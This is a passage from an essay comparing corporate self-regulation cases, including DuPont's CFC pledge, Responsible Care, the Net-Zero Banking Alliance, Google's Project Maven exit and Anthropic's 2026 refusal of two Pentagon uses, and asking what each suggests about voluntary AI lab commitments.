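Falkner argues that DuPont's decision changed the debate. The panel's report was inconclusive and prescribed no policy, and most industries that used CFCs still considered a 50% cut a reasonable compromise. Once the biggest producer said it could stop completely, it became harder to argue that a phase-out was technically impossible. Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called the announcement "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. Amodei hopes for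 legislation by this route.

But every producer had seen the same ozone findings. An ICI manager said DuPont's announcement was no great change because it had been quite clear that these chemicals would eventually disappear. Inside DuPont, the vice-president for external affairs urged his colleagues to go first because he expected other producers to withdraw publicly if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. He may have exaggerated to persuade them. Hoechst's commitment came after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut. Thomas cited the ozone scientists when he first said, in September 1988, that countries must go beyond the treaty, according to a Los Angeles Times news brief, *The Nation* (1988).

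DuPont's pledge probably sped up the phase-out of CFCs, but it is hard to believe that they would have lasted long without it. Similarly, OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, but it might eventually have done so without Anthropic's example.

### DuPont's commercial motive

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to gain from a worldwide phase-out. Its two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, because the industry had too much capacity and large customers demanded discounts. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the research and engineering skills to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while cheap CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs everywhere. It had already announced its support for international limits in September 1986.

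DuPont said the decision was about science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Some observers suspected that expiring patents were the reason, but DuPont officials denied this. Smith (1998) writes in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* that the CFC patents expired in the 1940s.

The substitutes were also risky. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that DuPont's leading candidate for refrigeration still needed at least five years of safety tests, and that a promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. Later, electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall profits from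 scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

CFCs were also still profitable in 1988. An analyst told The Christian Science Monitor that DuPont's profits from them had risen 50% in 1987, and the EPA expected the five US producers to gain about $7 billion as the treaty made supplies scarce. If DuPont had been purely selfish, it might have collected those profits for as long as the treaty allowed. The hope of selling substitutes explains why the company could afford to change its mind, but the new ozone findings better explain why it did so that month. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that science, politics and economic incentives were all necessary for the treaty.

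Critics could make a similar accusation against an AI lab that campaigns for rules it already follows, since the rules would burden its rivals more. The lab's self-interest would be a reason to check its claims about the rules, but the rules could still do good, just as the CFC phase-out protected the ozone layer whatever DuPont's motives were.

### Why DuPont's rivals could not simply take over its customers

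The history of CFCs in spray cans shows why it matters whether rivals face limits too. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a consumer-products company, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other large companies followed, which put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and in 1978 the US government banned CFC propellants. Most European governments refused to do the same, so their producers could keep selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the ban.

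In 1988 the Montreal Protocol was about to limit CFC production in the main producing countries. A refrigeration industry official suspected that other companies would fill the gap if DuPont stopped, but a foreign rival could expand only as far as its own country's shrinking limit allowed. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and the White House accord of September 2026 does not limit how fast other labs can go if one slows down.

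Spray cans are also an example of a race to the top. After the treaty, European aerosol makers planned to switch to a less harmful relative of CFCs. Then Johnson Wax and a few other companies began advertising products with no ozone-destroying chemicals as "ozone friendly", and the rest of the industry dropped those chemicals too. The alternative propellants were cheaper to use once a company had converted its plant, and shoppers could choose between the cans.

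Even a very weak company can set an example under such conditions. In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead of CFCs or the chemical industry's preferred substitutes. The main German manufacturers opposed the idea until they saw the market shifting and their own reputations suffering. According to Falkner, hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90% of the German household market by 1996. They did not catch on in North America, largely because of safety rules. Amodei thinks an AI lab has the most influence when it is at the frontier. This case suggests an exception when a safer product already exists and customers can recognize it.

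AI labs resemble the CFC producers in one helpful way, since a few companies dominate the business and can watch each other closely. But outsiders could tell DuPont that its condition for stopping had been met, because scientists could measure the ozone layer and producers reported how many tonnes of CFCs they made. A lab that promises to stop when its model becomes too dangerous has to rely on evaluations that experts dispute, and it usually judges the results itself. A phase-out is also easier when another product does the same job, and a less capable AI model is a poor substitute for a customer who wants the most capable one.

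### Pledges meant to forestall a law

DuPont wanted a law that bound everyone, but companies can also make promises in order to avoid a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives a theory of when this works. Citizens who want regulation have to put effort into informing themselves, organizing and lobbying. If companies clean up enough by themselves, the extra benefit of a law is no longer worth that effort.

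Suppose a strict law would give citizens benefits worth 10, and campaigning for it would cost them 4. If companies do nothing, citizens campaign and end up with 6. But if companies voluntarily provide benefits worth slightly more than 6, the law would add less than the 4 that campaigning costs, so nobody campaigns. Citizens end up slightly better off than if they had campaigned, and the companies avoid the most expensive part of the clean-up.

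In this example, the companies do more when the threat is stronger. They would have to provide benefits worth 9 to prevent campaigning if it cost only 1, but wouldn't need to do anything if it cost more than 10. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found a similar pattern in US data, with companies reducing their toxic releases more when membership of conservation groups was higher.

Forestalling a law can therefore be good for the public, but only if the companies do what people think they are doing. If citizens believe a pledge is worth 6 when it is worth 1, they give up a campaign that would have left them far better off. A voluntary pledge can also weaken the case for a law that the company making the pledge supports. For example, Anthropic's early adoption of rules it wants Congress to enact may persuade some legislators that a law is unnecessary.

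### Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner?

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989. The association's roughly 180 member companies, which made most of the industry's output, all had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

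By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries had copied it. But its codes required companies to have certain procedures, not to cut pollution by a set amount. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, but they could decide by how much. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had not expelled any company for failing to comply, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

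In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members had become cleaner. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the emissions US plants must report. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's reported emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

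Members were dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they did not improve faster. In King and Lenox's main comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. That second test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to companies outside it.

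King and Lenox give two reasons why a pledge might attract poor performers. A company with a bad record has more to gain from advice and from a respectable label. Outsiders also find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones once everyone has the same label. This could happen with AI safety policies too, although there are few enough frontier labs for outsiders to examine each one.

Companies may have joined because they expected trouble reducing pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead a company to join, but would not directly clean up its plant in Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants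 from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounted to losing nearly four years of progress.

The exact size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, membership made no difference on average in most tests and increased toxic air pollution by 7–9% in a few. But neither version found that members cut pollution more than non-members, nor did King and Lenox, who used a different method.

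In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Accidents might differ from routine pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

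That is somewhat encouraging for AI, because the catastrophes that labs worry about would harm the labs too. But chemical accidents were common enough for companies to learn which precautions worked, and for researchers to count the results. A lab can't learn that way from a catastrophe that has never happened. The chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in the United States, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Frontier AI is probably one of them, since nobody publishes a yearly figure for how dangerous each lab is.

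### Outside certification

As a remedy, King and Lenox had recommended that outsiders check compliance. By October 2002 the industry had announced a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member of Responsible Care needed independent certification.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants, found no significant effect on accidents either. Perhaps this is because the original codes set no target for pollution,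 and an auditor can confirm that a plant has a waste-reduction programme even if the programme removes very little waste.

The US nuclear industry had a stronger system. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They add that the industry had fewer companies and that regulation reduced competition between them. Anthropic's pledge on evaluators would give outsiders much more information than a certificate does, but the nuclear inspectors could also turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant.

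### The collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to cut the emissions they finance through loans and investments to net zero by 2050. The United Nations Environment Programme's finance arm launched the alliance in April 2021, and at its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). It began losing members in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election promising more oil and gas production. Some US lawmakers also alleged that membership violated antitrust law, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

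Goldman Sachs left the alliance, which had taken more than three years to build, in early December 2024. The other five of the six largest US banks followed within about a month, then Canadian banks, and then banks elsewhere. In April 2025 the alliance issued new guidance that gave banks more flexibility over their climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). Several more prominent banks still left, and in late August the alliance suspended its work and asked the remaining members to vote on its future (Grogan-Fenn, *Zeroing Out*, 2025). On October 3, about ten months after Goldman Sachs left, the alliance announced that it was closing immediately.

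The speed of the collapse suggests that each exit encouraged others. Suppose ten banks belong to an alliance, and one leaves for political reasons. Of the remaining nine, one will stay only if it has nine fellow members, another only if it has eight, and so on down to one. Each bank now has eight fellow members, so the bank that needs nine leaves. That leaves the others with seven each, so the bank that needs eight leaves too, and the exits continue until no members remain. If the bank that needed nine had needed only eight, no other bank would have left after the first. An alliance can therefore look stable for years even if its survival depends on a few hesitant members.

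But the large US banks all faced the same new government and antitrust allegations at the same time, so they might have left regardless of what the others did. The later departures of foreign banks are better evidence that some banks left because others had, since US lawmakers had less power over them. This evidence is not conclusive either, because many foreign banks do business in the United States and climate policy was losing support in Europe too.

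A bank could keep its own climate targets after leaving the alliance, and the alliance's guidance stayed available. A bank could also have joined without changing its lending much. The alliance's collapse therefore shows that public commitments can disappear faster than they accumulate, but not how much lending changed when banks joined or left.

AI labs that agree to slow down together could face similar antitrust allegations. A lab that pledges alone has less to fear, because it has made no agreement with its competitors. It is still exposed to political pressure, though, and has no fellow members to share the criticism.

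The number of companies in a pledge also matters. The trade publication ESG Dive reported that a parallel group for asset managers suspended all its activities in early 2025, shortly after BlackRock, its largest member, left. Only six companies signed the White House accord on AI, so one departure would remove a much larger share of the group than a single bank's exit did.

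## Refusing a government customer: Google, IBM and Anthropic

Outsiders can follow the effects of a refusal to sell more easily than they could tell whether a bank's lending changed when it left the climate alliance. The refused customer usually still wants the product and looks for another supplier. Google gave up a military contract in 2018, IBM left the facial recognition business in 2020, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for two purposes. Each time, rivals had to decide whether to refuse too or take the work.

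### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, a Defense Department programme begun in April 2017, uses machine learning to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was supplying software for it. Google replied the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. More than 3,000 employees still signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

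Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles, in which he promised that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This promise was narrower than the letter's demand, since Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and veterans' healthcare. Still, the principles restrained Google. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit them.

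Other companies took over Google's part of Maven. In March 2019 The Intercept reported that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told staff that another contractor would continue the work and might run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. The Intercept also reported that Anduril, a weapons startup, had joined the project. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, became the main supplier and in May 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

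The refusal did not become a norm among big technology companies either. In October 2018 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the country would be in trouble if such companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote the same month that Microsoft would keep selling to the military and try to influence policy by taking part in the debate. OpenAI's usage rules prohibited "military and warfare" uses until OpenAI deleted those words in January 2024. That November Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies, and Anthropic agreed with Palantir to supply its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies.

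Google removed its own pledge on February 4, 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, pointed to a global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer lists any applications that it will not pursue.

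By then the pledge had lasted more than six and a half years. Hassabis and Manyika wrote about rivalry between countries, but Google's commercial rivals had also moved into defense work over the previous year. The staff who had won the pledge had lost much of their power too. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The controversy over Maven may have affected the Defense Department more than Google's rivals. In February 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for AI that an advisory board had spent more than a year developing. The department needed engineers to trust it, and Maven had shown that many did not. But it had other reasons to want rules for a new kind of weapon, so Google's refusal was at most one cause.

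### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft on facial recognition

On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He opposed using any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national debate on whether police should use facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft announced their own limits within three days.

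| Company | Date in 2020 | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | June 8 | Offering general-purpose facial recognition software to any customer | No end date |
| Amazon | June 10 | Police use of its Rekognition face-matching service | One year, then "until further notice" from May 2021 |
| Microsoft | June 11 | Sales of facial recognition to US police departments | Until Congress passes a national law grounded in human rights |

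The limits were narrower than they sounded, though this looks like the fastest race to the top of the three cases. Amazon still let organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims use Rekognition, and its service terms apply the moratorium to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found that a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project using Rekognition. According to the inventory, the project searched images and video for things like weapons and nudity, which might not involve matching faces. Microsoft's promise covered police departments in the United States, so it left out police abroad and did not clearly include federal agencies.

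IBM's exit also had limits. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM argued that the system was not a general-purpose product and would not support mass surveillance. That argument fits the wording of Krishna's letter, but probably not what most readers understood the letter to mean in 2020.

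Companies that specialise in facial recognition, including NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, kept selling it to police. Clearview matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the internet, and in March 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had never been the main suppliers. But the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, stopped using Rekognition, so at least some police practice changed along with the announcements.

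Amazon reversed a policy it had defended for two years just two days after IBM's letter. That is a short time for such a large company, which suggests that IBM either tipped a decision that was already close or had no effect on it. All three companies faced the same protests. On the day of the letter, Democrats in Congress also introduced a police reform bill that included limits on facial recognition with body cameras, and Krishna addressed the letter to the bill's sponsors.

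Researchers had also been publishing evidence against these products since 2018. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's system was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none of the three was wrong for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up study in January 2019 put Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women at 31.4%, which Amazon disputed. In December 2019 the US government's standards institute, NIST, found that many face-matching algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. San Francisco had already banned its police from using the technology.

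Microsoft is the clearest example of a company that would probably have announced a limit anyway. Smith had been asking for regulation since July 2018, had described turning down a Californian police force, and said in June 2020 that Microsoft was not selling the technology to US police. Microsoft therefore gave up very little by announcing a limit. IBM is more likely to have influenced Amazon, which had resisted its critics for longer. But neither company followed IBM in leaving the business entirely. IBM probably affected when its rivals spoke, and perhaps made it awkward for them to stay silent. Smith announced Microsoft's position in a live interview with The Washington Post, which is roughly how Amodei imagines a pledge spreading between companies through the press.

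### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the military while limiting how it used Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

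Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defense, and wrote that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

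The department held that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the military does. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, complained that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company for permission if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supports the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The worry is reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a company's approval in the middle of an operation. But the same restrictions were in force when the department granted Anthropic a top secret clearance, and Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the adoption of Claude.

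On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had already agreed to put its Grok models on classified systems. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27. After that, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

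Amodei refused on February 26, the same month Anthropic loosened its own scaling policy. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which Congress had created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also forbade any company doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

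That went beyond displacement, because Hegseth was also trying to take away Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of the disputed contract.

### Who replaced Claude

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of the ban. On May 1 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies that would put their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Google, which had abandoned a contract for drone footage eight years earlier, had now accepted classified military work on these terms.

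Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by September 10, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The work for Maven, which had used Claude through Palantir's software, had moved months earlier. Maven had now lost two AI suppliers that objected to some military uses, and the department had replaced both.

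The move was slow, though. In March the department's chief information officer had given its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That period would have ended on September 1, and part of the work was still unfinished nine days later. A court order had suspended some of the ban, but the delay also reflects how much the department had relied on Claude. Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". That reliance gave Anthropic more bargaining power than Google had in 2018. The department responded by signing up several suppliers, so the next lab to refuse will have less bargaining power than Anthropic did.

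It is hard to tell whether the replacements were as good. Michael said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, mostly because the government's platform lacked features such as agents. Some agencies also kept dealing with Anthropic because they wanted its newest model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Claude Mythos in April, less than two months after Trump had told every agency to stop.

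### What OpenAI's agreement restricts

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. Two match Anthropic's, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The third covers high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI considers its agreement stricter than Anthropic's earlier contract. It asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

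The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the phrase Anthropic rejected. It adds limits that mostly follow existing law. For example, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This rules out little by itself, because no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the terms.

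OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. It runs them in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared OpenAI engineers involved, and does not install them on devices such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Keeping the models in the cloud may well prevent a drone from running ChatGPT, but a cloud model could still help choose the drone's targets.

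There is some evidence that Anthropic's refusal changed what a rival asked for on surveillance. OpenAI's original terms prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for the use of purchased records, the specific gap that Amodei had described. On March 2, four days after Amodei's statement, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI's own staff and outside critics were also pressing the company that weekend, so the credit isn't Anthropic's alone, but few people would have been reading the contract so closely without the dispute.

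The new wording prohibits intentional and deliberate surveillance, which leaves open what happens to data about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department about this in a July 6 letter (Warren, 2026). She also asked whether it had offered any of the eight companies terms that it had refused to Anthropic, and complained that it had given Congress almost no details of the contracts. Until someone publishes the contracts, outsiders can compare the labs' red lines but not the terms each lab signed.

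### The reaction of rivals' staff

Amodei's theory depends heavily on employees, and many did side with Anthropic. More than 100 Google AI workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same two limits, The Decoder reported. Others signed a public letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "continue to refuse" the department's demands. It had more than 200 signatures on February 27, while the department was still negotiating with both companies, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The count soon passed 450, with almost 400 from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. It had reached nearly 900 when Fortune (2026) covered a court brief that employees of both companies had filed in support of Anthropic.

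Each lab had more reason to refuse if it expected the others to, as in an assurance game. If they had all refused, the department would have had to compromise or do without the best models. But xAI already had an agreement with the department, which would therefore still have had one supplier if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all refused.

OpenAI signed anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics operations, resigned on March 7. Oreskovic (2026) reported that she objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorization. A senior resignation ought to worry a lab, but one is too few to change the business case for a government contract. At Google in 2018, employees were objecting to work their company had already begun, and the contract was small. In 2026, nearly 900 signatures did not keep either company out of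 the May agreements.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had used two different laws to label it. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the broader measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had punished it without due process. The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The memorandum called Anthropic hostile, but two days later Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

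The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result under the other law. It refused in April to suspend the label, and on September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

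On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

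Even a complete victory would not bring the contract back, since Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The litigation matters more for the next company that considers refusing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the decision stands, a lab that considers copying Anthropic has to weigh the risk of a similar label as well as the lost sale. If the full court reverses it, refusing becomes less risky for every lab.

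### Why rivals joined IBM's refusal more readily

Amazon and Microsoft could limit sales of facial recognition to police because they earned almost nothing from them. Clearview depended on police for its business and could not follow without shutting down. Similarly, after Google left Maven, the work went to Anduril and Palantir, which had built their businesses around government customers. A refusal spreads most easily among companies that barely need the customer, and those companies usually don't supply most of the product.

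OpenAI and Google do not depend on military revenue either, yet they signed. One difference is that none of the roughly 18,000 separate police agencies in the United States could punish Amazon for its moratorium, while the Defense Department is a single buyer backed by the rest of the government. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The department could also use each new supplier to put pressure on the one holding out. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give up its limits.

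Public attention helped in all three cases, but its effects differed. In 2018 the pressure came mostly from inside Google, so it influenced Google but left Amazon and Microsoft free to disagree openly. During the national debate over police violence in June 2020, a company could respond with an announcement that required little sacrifice. In 2026 attention turned to OpenAI within hours of its agreement. This led to stronger wording on surveillance within three days, but OpenAI did not withdraw from the agreement.

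The refusals also differed in how easy they were to check. Customers could see that IBM no longer offered its software. Amazon's moratorium was harder to verify, since the head of its cloud business had told the PBS programme *Frontline* a few months earlier that he didn't think the company knew how many police departments were using the technology. Google's pledge depended on whether a system's main purpose was to injure people, which Google judged for itself. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage can be used for that purpose or for others.

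Anthropic had no way to check whether the department kept to the limits it set, because the department or a contractor runs the model on systems where Anthropic can't see the prompts or shut the model down. Lin treated this as strong evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage a military operation, but it also means that Anthropic would have had to trust the department's word on surveillance and weapons. OpenAI says it can verify its red lines because it runs the models and filters itself. That gives OpenAI far more practical control over military use than Anthropic ever had, although the department's stated objection to Anthropic was that a supplier might interfere. The department seems to have objected more to a company publicly claiming the right to refuse than to a company having the technical ability to do so.

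## Holding back a finished model, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A lab that holds back a finished model turns away every customer for that model, usually for a limited time. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, Google and Anthropic with chatbots in 2021 and 2022, and Anthropic again with Claude Mythos in 2026. Each time, other developers soon had comparable models and had to decide whether to hold theirs back too.

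### GPT-2 and the norm OpenAI hoped to set

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The company announced it on February 14, 2019, but released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) warned that people might use such models to automate fake news, spam and abuse. Two of the people credited with the work, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

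OpenAI held back GPT-2 to influence other researchers as well as to prevent misuse. Biologists and security researchers had long argued about when to publish dangerous findings, and OpenAI thought the AI community would eventually need its own norms. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would publish one at first and to allow time for discussion.

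The company then released GPT-2 in stages, publishing a version with 355 million parameters (weights) in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The delay gave researchers time to study how people used each version before the next one came out.

Several groups followed OpenAI's example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Hugging Face, a start-up that distributes AI models, released a chatbot demo but not its large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, which wrote convincing fake news, and withheld the larger versions. AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21's choice is the best evidence that OpenAI had some influence, because worry about misuse alone would have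 given the company no particular reason to stop at that size.

The hold still failed to stop a full-size model from becoming public. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published the largest version. Then two master's students at Brown University, with no experience in language modelling, trained their own copy using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published the weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that withholding the model offered little security because so many people could replicate it. They also thought that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They had adapted Grover's code, so Grover's developers, who had followed OpenAI's example, had unintentionally made the hold easier to get around.

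OpenAI released the full model that November anyway, and explained its reasons in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. Another research group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had published larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give future developers a complete "test case" of a staged release.

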